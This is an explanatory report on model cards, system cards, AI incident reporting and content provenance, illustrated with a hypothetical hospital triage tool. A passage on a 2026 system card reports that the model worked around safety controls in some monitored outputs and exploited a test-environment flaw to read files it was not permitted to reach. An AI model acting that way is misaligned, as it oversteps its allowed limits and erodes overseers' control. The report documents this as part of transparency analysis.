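# Transparency Records for Deployed AI: Model Cards, Incident Reports and Content Provenance

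## What are model cards, incident reports and provenance records, and who are they for?

Model cards, incident reports and provenance records are documents that people outside an artificial intelligence (AI) company can use to examine its systems and their output. A model card describes what a trained model is for, how its makers tested it and where it falls short. An incident report describes an event in which an AI system caused harm or, on some definitions, nearly did. A provenance record describes how a single piece of content, such as a photograph or a letter, was made and changed. Model cards came out of machine-learning research. Incident reporting is much older and comes from industries like aviation and nuclear power. Provenance records were a response to concern about doctored media. Lawmakers in the European Union and California have now made some of this documentation compulsory.

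Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed a one- or two-page record to accompany every released model, because buyers could not tell how a model would behave before they used it. Commercial face-recognition systems had failed to detect the face of Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, and it took research by her and her colleagues, on products already in use, to show that such systems made far more errors on darker-skinned women. The main part of the proposal is therefore disaggregated evaluation, which means reporting test results separately for each group or condition as well as on average. Leading AI developers now publish a much longer version, the system card, which covers a model as deployed, including its safeguards and safety tests.

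There is less agreement about what an incident is. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses a broad working definition that includes both events that caused real-world harm and near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. The AI Incident Database, a public collection to which anyone can submit, also accepts near misses. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries whose definitions many governments borrow, counts only events that led to harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares these definitions and finds the same split across the field, with most policy documents using narrower definitions.

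The main standard for content provenance comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which defines provenance as the facts about the history of a piece of digital content. Its format, the C2PA manifest, is a digitally signed record of a file's origin and edits. Users see it under the name Content Credentials. Watermarking is a different technique that hides a detectable signal in the content itself.

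In this report, "provenance" always refers to the origin of content. The word has other uses in AI, which cause confusion. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to training data, where it covers a dataset's sources and licences. Security engineers apply it to model files, where it covers who produced a file and whether anyone has tampered with it since.

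### One hospital tool

Suppose a hospital buys an AI tool for its emergency department. The tool reads the nurse's notes on each new patient and suggests how urgent the case is. Later it drafts the letter the patient takes home. The vendor is a small company that built both functions on a large AI developer's general-purpose model, which can do many different tasks.

The head of the department wants to know whether the tool ranks patients over eighty as accurately as it ranks patients of forty. The model card can show this if the vendor broke down its results by age. There may be two cards, one from the vendor and one from the large developer whose model the tool uses. Only the vendor's is likely to help, because the developer had no particular reason to test its model on triage.

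In March the tool puts a man with chest pain in the lowest category, and he has a heart attack in the waiting room. The model card was written before the launch, so it cannot cover this. An incident report should record what happened, which version was running and what the hospital did next. If a nurse had disagreed with the tool and moved the man to the front of the queue in time to prevent harm, the tool would have made the same mistake, but it would not count as an incident under the OECD's definition because he was not harmed.

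A patient who receives a letter advising her to stop taking her blood thinner may wonder whether a doctor wrote it. A provenance record in the letter's digital file could show that AI software generated the text and that nobody had altered the file since the software signed it. C2PA states that provenance information alone cannot establish whether content is true or accurate, so the record could not show whether the advice was sound. If the hospital prints the letter and mails it, the record stays on the server with the digital file.

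### Who reads them

The same tool puts different decisions in front of different people.

| Reader | What they have to decide | Where they would look first |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer (the hospital) | Whether to buy the tool, for which patients, and how closely staff must check it | The model card, then any past incidents |
| Regulator | Whether to investigate, order a correction or impose a fine | Incident reports, read against the card |
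| Auditor (an outside party that checks a developer's claims against evidence) | Whether the vendor's stated results hold up | The card, then the evidence behind it |
| Researcher | Which failures recur across products, and why | Collections of incident reports |
| Affected person (the patient) | Whether to trust the letter, ask for a human review or complain | The provenance record on the letter |

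Mitchell and colleagues intended model cards for most of these readers and for several groups inside the industry, such as software developers who design products around a model's predictions. They also hoped that people affected by a model would use its card to pursue remedies, which is an ambitious goal for a two-page document. Unlike everyone else in the table, the patient did not choose the tool, probably does not know its name and cannot go elsewhere in the middle of an emergency.

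Some readers are less directly involved with AI systems. Wei and Heim note that insurers can use incident data to estimate risks for their policies. The examples in C2PA's explainer include a man whose friend sends him an alarming video, and a human rights organisation that wants footage of police violence to stand up in court. Both have to decide how much to trust a file from someone else, and a table of test scores wouldn't help them do that.

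### What disclosure can achieve

Disclosure can help these readers choose better and check companies' claims. It can also deter carelessness and help a whole industry learn from its failures. These effects work in different ways, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

Mitchell and colleagues originally argued that if model cards became standard, buyers could compare models, and developers would have a reason to supply the information buyers wanted. Nutrition labels rest on the same logic, which Shen and colleagues think fails easily. Readers have to understand the disclosure and have an alternative product to switch to, and the company has to respond by changing its conduct, not just its wording. American home loans come with some 50 disclosure forms, which overwhelm borrowers and have not curbed predatory lending. When food makers had to disclose sesame as an allergen, more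 products listed it, because a company runs little risk of a penalty for over-reporting. A triage vendor could similarly mark every patient group "use with caution", which would protect the vendor without informing the hospital. Even clear information may not help much. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) cites experiments in which people made no better decisions with a model designed to be easy to interpret. A hospital with a procurement team should do better than a lone borrower, but only if it has a second tool to compare.

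Checking needs fewer readers, since one competent auditor can test a published figure. If the vendor's model card gives an error rate for patients over eighty, an auditor can rerun the test and dispute the figure if the result differs. But someone has to do the checking, and the history of food labels is discouraging. Shen and colleagues recount that the US Food and Drug Administration sampled products at random in 1994 and found that 48% misrepresented their vitamin A and C content. The agency and its counterpart at the Department of Agriculture later stopped checking by random sampling, and from 1998 to 2008 the FDA won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. AI adds a technical obstacle, because querying a model cannot reveal, for instance, whether people consented to the use of their data in training. Provenance records are easier to check. Software can automatically verify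 a C2PA signature and detect any change to the file since it was signed. This shows whether the record is intact and whether the signer is on a trusted list, but not whether the content is true.

Transparency records can deter bad practice before anyone reads them. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) quotes the public administration scholar Mark Bovens on organisations that foresee a bad verdict and adjust their policies in advance. For example, a vendor that knows it will have to publish its results for people over eighty may run the test early and fix the fault before launch. Much of this pressure is limited because it depends on reputation. *The uncertain relationship between transparency and accountability* says that transparency "mobilises the power of shame", but that the shameless may not be vulnerable to exposure. A well-known developer also has more to lose from an embarrassing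 model card than an obscure vendor does.

The main reason to report incidents is to learn from failures. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that a reporting system open to both developers and users would promote continuous learning and narrow the information gap between government and industry. The OECD's *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* similarly aims to help policymakers identify high-risk systems and understand emerging risks. Reporting in older industries can be thorough. A study cited by Wei and Heim estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. Most of those reports came through one central system, and at least ten others filled in gaps. Sidhu and colleagues found that AI has no widely adopted system for collecting reports of near misses. The nurse who caught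 the triage error in time may therefore have nowhere outside the hospital to report it.

The goals of learning and deterrence also conflict. People report their own mistakes more readily when they don't expect punishment, and a regulator that issued fines based on voluntary reports would soon stop receiving them. Wei and Heim write that, for this reason, few reporting systems serve both safety learning and accountability. They suggest that AI may need separate channels, such as a voluntary scheme for companies to share information and a channel for citizens' complaints that can lead to an audit.

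### Why publication is not accountability

A company can publish a great deal without being accountable. Kun uses the standard definition from political science, in which accountability is a relationship between an agent and a forum that has the standing to judge it. The forum must be able to demand information about what the agent did, discuss that information with the agent, and impose a sanction. Kun writes, "If there is no sanction, then there is no accountability." Kun's example is Magna Carta, which in 1215 gave the English barons the right to elect twenty-five of their number to oversee the king. Any four of the twenty-five could bring a grievance to the king and claim redress, and if none came, the twenty-five could enforce the charter "with all their might".

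Publishing a model card meets at most the first condition, and only partly, because the vendor chooses what to include and readers have no right to demand more. Suppose the vendor discloses in the hospital tool's public model card that the tool misses one in five heart attacks among women under fifty. The vendor can still sell the tool unchanged unless the hospital can cancel the contract, a regulator can order a correction, or an injured patient can sue.

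Shen and colleagues describe three ways disclosure laws can fail. A law may require information that doesn't serve its stated goal, it may go unenforced, or it may produce accurate disclosures that change nobody's behaviour. Their main example of weak enforcement is California's AB 2013, a law on disclosing training data. It names no agency to enforce it, and penalties under the state's general unfair competition law are capped at $2,500 per violation. An honest disclosure could invite a copyright suit that costs far more, so a developer might rationally choose to break the disclosure law. By contrast, fines for breaching the transparency rules in the EU's AI Act can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

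Publication can still be useful. On Kun's account, the forum can be a manager reviewing a developer's work or a campaign group that commissions an audit and publicises the result, not only a court. Either of them needs information to start from. But the records only supply that information, and someone with power over the vendor has to act on it.

### When the European rules take effect

In the European Union, that power depends for now on when the AI Act's rules start to apply. The Act became law on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages, with its rules for high-risk AI systems originally due on 2 August 2026. High-risk systems are those in listed sensitive uses, such as hiring or credit, and those that serve as safety parts of regulated products. Six days before the deadline, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force and postponed these rules. The recitals of the Omnibus,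 formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attribute the postponement to delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The European Commission had wanted the new start date to depend on when those standards were ready. Parliament and the member states' Council insisted on fixed dates instead, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

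The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now includes these steps:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers (developers) of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties; marking of AI-generated content by systems new to the market |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking of AI-generated content by systems on the market before 2 August 2026 |
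| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems in listed sensitive uses |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products |

The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) explains that the marking duty requires providers to label synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format. Since 2 December 2026, the duty has covered both old and new systems.

Different parts of the hospital tool come under the law in different years. The Commission can already enforce the duties on the developer of the underlying model, and the letters must already be marked. Emergency triage is on the Act's list of sensitive uses, so the high-risk requirements will not apply to the triage function until December 2027, or until August 2028 if it counts as part of a regulated medical device. They may apply even later, because high-risk systems on the market before the relevant date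 are exempt unless their makers substantially modify them afterwards, according to *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by another law firm, Orrick. Systems intended for public authorities, which might include a public hospital, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

California's approach is narrower. SB 53, a 2025 law, requires developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. According to Sidhu and colleagues, developers have 15 days to report an incident, but must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

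## What does a model card contain, and how did it grow into the system card?

When Mitchell and colleagues presented the model card at a conference in January 2019, other industries had already learned to test products on more than the typical user. Crash-test engineers started using dummies with typically female characteristics only after researchers found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in side impacts. Some drugs tested only on men led to overdoses in women, and in 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration began requiring trial results by age, race and gender. Machine learning had no standard stress tests and no standard format for reporting the tests developers ran. The model card provided that format but let developers choose the tests.

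### The nine parts

The card opens with *model details*, which list the model's developer, date, version, type and licence, and where to send questions. The developer's name helps readers spot conflicts of interest, and the version number lets them match a known bug to the right release. *Intended use* describes the tasks and users the developers had in mind. It also lists uses they advise against, in the style of warning labels on toys. For example, a text classifier's card might advise against using it on very short passages.

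*Factors* are things that could change how well the model works, including groups of people, instruments such as the camera that took a photograph, and surroundings such as poor light. Developers list the factors they think are relevant, then the ones they tested, and explain any difference. For example, the developers of a face detector might explain that they knew skin type mattered but couldn't test its effect because they had no photographs labelled by skin type.

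Under *metrics*, developers explain how they measured errors and why they chose those measures. The choice usually favors some people over others. For example, the operator of a surveillance system mostly wants it to miss nobody, while the people under surveillance want few false alarms. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend publishing all the error rates and explaining which ones the developers put first. This part also gives the decision threshold, the score above which the model's answer counts as a yes. Raising the threshold produces fewer false alarms and more misses.

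The *evaluation data* and *training data* sections describe the datasets that developers used to test and build the model. Test data should be public, so that others can repeat the test, and should include hard cases as well as typical ones. The paper recommends the same detail about training data, but if that data is proprietary, developers should at least describe how it divides among the relevant groups.

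The *quantitative analyses* give the results for each factor separately and for combinations of factors, with margins of error where possible. *Ethical considerations* include whether the model uses sensitive data or will inform decisions about health. *Caveats and recommendations* cover any remaining concerns, including any groups missing from the test data.

One of the paper's two sample cards covers a model that detects smiles in photographs. Its developers meant it for uses such as finding smiling photos or describing pictures to blind people. They advise against using it to read emotions, because the people who labelled the photos judged only how each face looked. The card lists gender, age, race, skin type, camera and lighting as potentially relevant factors. The developers tested the model only by gender and age, since no public dataset of smiles had labels for the other factors.

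Each of the model's four error rates was between 4% and 14% overall, but the rates varied across groups. When the model labelled someone as smiling, it was wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. It also missed real smiles more often in men than in women. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that the model might suit an app that picks out fun moments, but perhaps not a product for a diverse audience.

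### What an average hides

The vendor of the hospital triage tool could run the same kind of disaggregated evaluation. Suppose it tests the tool on 1,000 past patients whose correct priority is already known, and gets these (invented) results:

| Group | Test cases | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: patients under eighty | 900 | 27 | 3% |
| B: patients of eighty and over | 100 | 20 | 20% |
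| All patients | 1,000 | 47 | 4.7% |

The 4.7% is a correct weighted average, 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 20%, but it describes neither group. It is closer to group A's rate because group A is larger. A patient in group B is almost seven times as likely as one in group A to get the wrong priority.

The weights also come from the vendor's test set, not the hospital. If half of the hospital's emergency patients are eighty or over, it should expect errors in 11.5% of cases. A buyer needs the separate figures to calculate this for its own patients. With only the average, it may reasonably expect the tool to be wrong less than one time in twenty.

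Testing one factor at a time can still miss a problem. Suppose the vendor runs another test, with 100 patients in each combination of age and sex:

| | Under fifty | Fifty and over | Both ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 18 errors (18%) | 2 errors (2%) | 20 in 200 (10%) |
| Men | 2 errors (2%) | 18 errors (18%) | 20 in 200 (10%) |
| Both sexes | 20 in 200 (10%) | 20 in 200 (10%) | 40 in 400 (10%) |

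The tool's error rate for younger women and older men is nine times its rate for the other patients. If a card reported error rates only by sex and by age separately, the tool would appear to work equally well for everyone, because women and men have the same overall rate, and so do younger and older patients.

Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the point with a lawsuit that the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw made famous. In a failed 1976 suit, Emma DeGraffenreid and others accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women in hiring. The judges reasoned that the company could not be doing so because it hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for its factories. But the secretaries were all white, and the Black factory workers were all men.

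Combinations leave fewer cases in each group, which makes the error rates less certain. With 20 errors in 100 cases, the 95% confidence interval for group B runs from about 13% to 29%, still far from group A's rate. With 2 errors in 10 cases, it would run from about 6% to 51%, and the vendor would have learned very little. Someone also has to decide who belongs to which group. For race and gender, Mitchell and colleagues prefer labels that people chose for themselves, or else labels clearly marked as an observer's impression.

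### Datasheets and FactSheets

Similar documents exist for datasets and for whole AI services. Timnit Gebru, one of Mitchell's co-authors, had already proposed datasheets for datasets with another group. The idea came from the electronics industry, where a component comes with a sheet describing how it performs under different conditions. A datasheet describes how a dataset's makers built it and what they intended it for. IBM's FactSheets are suppliers' declarations about a whole AI service, which may combine several models. Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) note in *EvalCards* that some FactSheet fields concern the customer's workflow, the retention of usage data and the monitoring of the service.

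For the triage tool, a datasheet would describe the collection of nurses' notes, and a model card would describe the model trained on them. A FactSheet would describe what the hospital buys, including how long the vendor keeps patients' data. A hospital could sensibly ask for all three.

### Why general-purpose models strained the format

A smile detector has a single intended use, which determines most of its model card, including which groups matter, which errors are worst and what counts as realistic test data. The developer of a general-purpose model can't fill in those parts in the same way, because customers may use the model to write software, draft a contract or summarise a patient's notes.

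A general-purpose model's test scores are also harder to interpret, because its score on the same test can vary widely with the wording of the prompt and whether the prompt includes worked examples. Dhar and colleagues point out that the original model card has no set way to link each ability to a test, a prompt and a scoring method. It also has no dedicated place for safety tests.

Many of an AI product's safeguards are outside the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two products that run on the same model. Fable is open to everyone and has extra safeguards that block risky requests in fields such as biology. Mythos relaxes some of these safeguards for vetted organisations. A buyer could not learn what either product would refuse from a card that described only the shared model. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues,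 2025) compares a model to an engine, which needs a chassis, wheels and steering before it can take anyone anywhere.

Updates were already a problem for simpler models. The other sample card in the 2018 paper compares versions 1 and 5 of a toxic-comment detector. Version 1 did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and version 5 was much fairer. Mitchell and colleagues therefore wanted a new card with each release. This has led to many cards. OpenAI published one for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) eleven weeks later.

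Sidhpurwala and colleagues credit Meta with formalising the system card, based on the argument that risk arises in the whole system of data, model and product. Meta has published 22 system cards, mostly to explain to ordinary users how Facebook and Instagram rank the content they see. OpenAI and Anthropic use the term for long technical reports on safety tests, while Google still uses "model card" for its Gemini models.

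Even one company can use the terms loosely. The change log in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a correction from "model card" to "system card". The short form is still used where it fits best. For example, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists system cards for its larger products and a "model card" for an image classifier that only detects child sexual abuse material.

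### A system card from September 2026

Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long. All nine original parts have some counterpart in it, but in very different proportions.

| Original part | Counterpart in Anthropic's card |
|---|---|
| Model details | The developer, the two configurations and a knowledge cutoff of June 2026 |
| Intended use | A link to a separate usage policy, which sets out prohibited uses and conditions for high-risk ones |
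| Factors | No section of its own, though each chapter identifies the configuration under test |
| Metrics | A different measure for each test |
| Evaluation data | Dozens of public benchmarks and internal test sets |
| Training data | A short general description |
| Quantitative analyses | Most of the card, arranged by type of risk or ability |
| Ethical considerations | Whole chapters on dangerous capabilities, misuse, alignment and the model's own welfare |
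| Caveats and recommendations | Remarks throughout, and sections on the blind spots and reliability of the alignment tests |

After a three-page introduction, the card covers catastrophic risks. Anthropic compares the model with thresholds in its own safety policy. For example, it judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It holds this view "with some uncertainty". This kind of formal judgement about a danger, which determines what safeguards the product needs, had no equivalent in the original model card.

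The next chapters cover hacking ability, harmful requests and the model's safety as an agent, a system that takes actions such as running code. The alignment chapter, on whether the model behaves as its developers intend, takes up 49 pages. It includes conduct that Anthropic observed before the release. The model worked around safety controls to finish a user's task in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored. An outside tester also saw it exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it was not supposed to reach, and Anthropic rated this incident as low severity. A chapter on the model's welfare follows, and then 40 pages of ability tests.

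Outside testing is another addition. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later with the same main parts, includes a summary by the evaluation organisation METR, although Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. METR (2026) reports that it worked unpaid and tested the model over 10 business days. It wrote the first draft of the summary, Anthropic could review and edit the text, and METR approved the final version. This gives readers more evidence than a developer's results alone, but much less than a free-standing audit would.

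The largest loss is the breakdown of results by groups of people. Mitchell and colleagues had made it the core of the card, but Anthropic's card has no chapter or section on it. The nearest equivalents are three pages on a bias benchmark and two on performance in different languages. The bias benchmark tests whether a model's answers rely on stereotypes, not whether the model works equally well for each group. A hospital would find two pages of healthcare results from two general benchmarks, but it would still need the vendor's own card for the triage tool's results on patients over eighty.

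Descriptions of training data have also shrunk. Anthropic describes a mix of public web pages, public and private datasets and text generated by other models, and explains how its web crawler behaves. It does not give the breakdown by group that the 2018 paper set as a minimum. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is briefer still, with one sentence on "diverse datasets" and a filtering process that reduces personal information.

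OpenAI's card reports separate results for one group of people, users under 18, in six areas including self-harm and eating disorders. These results measure how well the model follows stricter rules for teenagers, so they don't compare its accuracy for teenagers and adults.

Despite the name, parts of a system card still describe the model alone. OpenAI ran its main safety benchmarks without the safeguards that surround the model in its products, to check that the model behaved well enough on its own. It also left them out when testing resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, and it notes that those results measure only one layer of protection. A reader who takes such figures as failure rates for ChatGPT will probably overestimate the risk. Sidhpurwala and colleagues complain that most system cards leave out the components around the model, such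 as databases and stored prompts, although loose access permissions may pose more risk than the model in an assistant that searches a company's files.

System cards handle updates better. OpenAI amended the Astra card on three dates in its first month and logged the changes publicly. One entry corrects the scores on a health benchmark, after OpenAI found that it had set up the test wrongly. The wrong figures had been public for 19 days, so a hospital that consulted the card in that time would have needed to check it again. OpenAI also updates a web page of test results between releases. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* quotes the company as saying that system cards "describe safety metrics at launch".

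Anthropic's format has at least been stable. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) goes through the November card for the next versions, which has the same section numbers as the September card. This makes Anthropic's models fairly easy to compare with one another. They are harder to compare with OpenAI's, since OpenAI divides its card differently and uses its own risk thresholds.

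### Proposals for repair

Several groups have proposed new formats since 2025. Most of these formats are meant to make test scores easier to interpret, and one focuses on what happens to a system after release.

Dhar and colleagues reviewed 68 papers on how developers report test results, and designed the EvalCard as a short summary to go with a general-purpose model. It lists every language the developers tested and the kinds of input and output, such as text or images. For each ability it gives the benchmark, the scoring method and the score, with separate columns for results with and without worked examples in the prompt. Safety tests have their own table, as do outside risk assessments, which are listed with the assessor's name and a link to the report. The proposal also asks developers to provide a form for challenging a claim and to name the team that must respond.

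The paper includes sample cards for real models. The card for OLMo 2, a small open model, lists scores of 85.1 on a set of school maths problems, with eight worked examples in the prompt, and 61.3 on a general knowledge test with no examples. The card for Qwen3-4B-Base lists 63 languages but has "N.A." in every field for safety tests and outside assessments. A reader might not notice these gaps in a long report, but they are hard to overlook in a one-page table.

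Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) introduce the similarly named Evaluation Cards in *EVALUATION CARDS*. They observe that developers have never widely adopted formats that require filling in another form, so their system gathers published results and benchmark descriptions automatically. It places every score on a path with five levels: a family of tests, any collection that combines several tests, the individual benchmark, a subdivision of it and the scoring rule. For the claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH, a well-known set of mathematics problems, the path shows that the figure is for accuracy on the "advanced-math" part of the MATH-500 benchmark, as reported by the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

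The system then adds four kinds of signal to each result. It flags missing settings that someone would need to repeat the test, and shows how complete the documentation is. It identifies whether the developer or an outside party reported the score, and lists known risks of the benchmark. It also warns when sources report different scores or use different set-ups. Researchers and policy readers see different versions of the page. Because the system relies on published material, it can flag a missing setting but can't supply it.

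STREAM, a 2025 reporting standard, is narrower and starts with chemical and biological tests. It asks developers to report what each test measures, how they ran it and how the results informed their decisions. To assess a judgement like Anthropic's on weapons, a reader needs to know which results suggested the model could not replace an expert and how much weight Anthropic gave each one.

None of these formats requires separate results for different groups of people. An EvalCard breaks down coverage by language, and an Evaluation Card uses whatever subdivisions the benchmark's designers chose, such as algebra and geometry. A buyer who wants a model's results for patients over eighty would still have to ask the vendor for something like the original model card.

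*Blueprints of Trust*, a paper by employees of the software company Red Hat, proposes a "hazard-aware" system card with three essential parts. A blueprint describes the system's components, including the version of each model and links to information about its training data, and states the system's intended scope. A hazard analysis lists the harms that testers found before release, the probability of each and the safeguard against it. The last part records which security flaws and safety hazards the developer has fixed in the current version. Each hazard gets an identifier such as ASH-2025-0023, modelled on those that security engineers already use for software flaws. Software would generate the card each time the developer builds a new version, and a customer's own software could block the installation of a version with an unresolved hazard.

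In the paper's invented example, users discover that a health chatbot can give dangerous medical advice when they frame their questions around celebrity wellness trends. The developer numbers the hazard, tightens the safeguards and publishes version 1.3 of the card, which lists the hazard, the fix and the date. If the triage vendor did the same after the man with chest pain had his heart attack, other hospitals using the tool could learn what went wrong and whether their version included the fix.

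The scheme depends on the vendor's willingness to record its own failures. Sidhpurwala and colleagues would also let each company number its own hazards until a central registry exists. They concede that this could lead to overlapping numbers and misinformation about what a hazard is and whether anyone has fixed it.

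## How complete and reliable are published cards?

Most published cards describe a model's training much more fully than how well the model works or where it fails. The evidence comes mainly from Hugging Face, a website where companies, universities and hobbyists share models for anyone to download, and from an index that scores the largest developers.

### Cards on Hugging Face

Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined all 74,970 model repositories on the site as of 1 October 2022 and found cards in 32,111, or 43%. The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of all downloads, so most models without cards had few users. They then used keywords to detect which of the usual sections each card contained.

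| Section | All 32,111 cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation (test results) | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

About one card in six had a section on test results, and about as many had one on limitations. Even among the 100 most popular models, more than half had no section on test results. The keyword search probably missed some sections with unusual wording, but that can hardly explain such a large gap between coverage of training and coverage of evaluation. Developers who reported results tended to give one overall figure instead of the separate results for each group that Mitchell and colleagues had wanted.

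The study also tested whether cards affect what people download. In November 2022, a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. The researchers compared weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, and did the same for 92 similar models that got no new card. In one batch of 16 models, downloads rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), with no significant change in the comparison group. In the other batch, of 26 models, they rose by 2.2%, about the same as in the comparison group.

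Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the larger batch, but the three weeks after the smaller batch also included Thanksgiving. The results are weak evidence that cards attract users. The study counted only downloads, so it provides no evidence that users chose more suitable models.

By July 2024 the site had 14 times as many cards, but a smaller share of them discussed risk. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) searched 461,181 cards for sections on risks, limitations, bias, misuse and similar topics. It found them in 64,116 cards, or 14%, compared with 17% in the 2022 data. About 85% of these sections had no real content. In 52,983 cards, the developer had left the template's request for information in place.

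That leaves 9,668 cards that included any information about risk, or 2% of the total. Many of these were copies, since only 2,672 cards had a risk section with its own wording. Rao and colleagues suspect that developers who adapt an existing model often reuse its card. The original warnings may still apply, but they can't cover anything the adaptation changed.

Most of those half a million models have hardly any users, so an average over all of them is a poor guide to the models that businesses adopt. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, that had the most downloads as of January 2026. All but two had a card, and 75% had safety-specific fields. But many of the safety sections contained only general disclaimers, such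 as that the model "may generate harmful content", and did not describe the tests or the conditions in which safeguards fail.

Chae and colleagues also counted safety-related keywords in each card and found that a model's popularity explained less than 1% of the variation. The developer's identity mattered much more. Cards for Meta's and Google's models had many of these keywords, while those for Alibaba's Qwen models had few. This is some evidence against Mitchell and colleagues' argument that demand from buyers would improve disclosure. It doesn't refute the argument, because all 500 models were already popular, and Liang and colleagues had found that the top 100 cards were 2.7 times as long as the average card.

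A smaller study, *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025), examined the contents of 100 Hugging Face cards more closely, grading 11 topics as detailed, merely mentioned or absent. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, its computing requirements and the measures used to test it. About 65% mentioned safety tests and 60% mentioned bias, often superficially. The study found 947 different section names across these cards and the documents for five leading commercial models. Information on how to use a model appeared under 97 of them, so comparing even two cards is slow for a buyer.

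*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) reports a similar pattern in AI bills of materials, machine-readable lists of a model's components. Fields identifying the model were almost always present, but those corresponding to a model card had the largest gaps.

### The harms that cards leave out

Rao and colleagues also compared the risks developers name with the harms that occur. They used a language model to sort 37,401 mentions of risk from the cards and 869 events from the AI Incident Database into the same seven categories.

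| Type of harm | Share of risks named in cards | Share of recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | 27% |
| System failures and limitations | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 2% |

Developers' two main concerns account for about half of the recorded incidents, so those concerns are warranted. The largest gap is in malicious use. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone make up 15% of incidents, including a case in which criminals used deepfake videos to cheat immigrants in Canada out of thousands of dollars. Of the card passages that Rao and colleagues quote, the closest to a warning is a note that a text-to-video model "outputs realistic faces", which a reader could take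 as a selling point.

Rao and colleagues think developers overlook these harms because the harms depend on how other people use a model. A developer can use a benchmark to measure how often a model mislabels a photograph, but not to predict how many criminals will download it.

The comparison is rough, though. The database relies on news reports, and journalists are more likely to cover a deepfake scam than a slow decline in the quality of office work. The two sources also cover different products. Most models on Hugging Face are language models, many of them small and specialised, while the incidents include a warehouse robot that punctured a can of bear spray. The card for a model that sorts film reviews has no reason to discuss fraud. The language model used to sort the risks also agreed with human labels on only 84% of a sample of 50.

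Overreliance is rare in both columns, but it may matter most to the hospital with the triage tool. If nurses gradually stop questioning the tool's rankings, newspapers probably won't report it, and the developer won't see it in a test of the model alone. Its low share of incidents is therefore weak evidence that the problem is small.

### Scores for the largest developers

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on what they disclose, in cards or elsewhere, about their flagship foundation (general-purpose) model. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), has 100 indicators, each worth one point if the company discloses enough. Thirty-four concern what went into the model, such as data, labour and computing power; 30 concern the model itself, including its abilities, risks and safeguards; and 36 concern its distribution,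 use and effects. One indicator covers the five largest sources of licensed training data, and another covers whether the developer allows outside researchers to test the model in good faith without fear of legal action.

The team asked 23 companies to submit reports on their own practices, and seven did. They compiled reports on six more from public information, using an AI agent to search for anything they had missed, and then scored all 13.

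The average score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 in the first edition in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last place with 14. *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a summary by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, reports that Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18. OpenAI lost 14 points, Google six, Anthropic five and Amazon two. Ten of the 13 companies disclosed nothing about the energy use, carbon emissions or water use involved in building their models.

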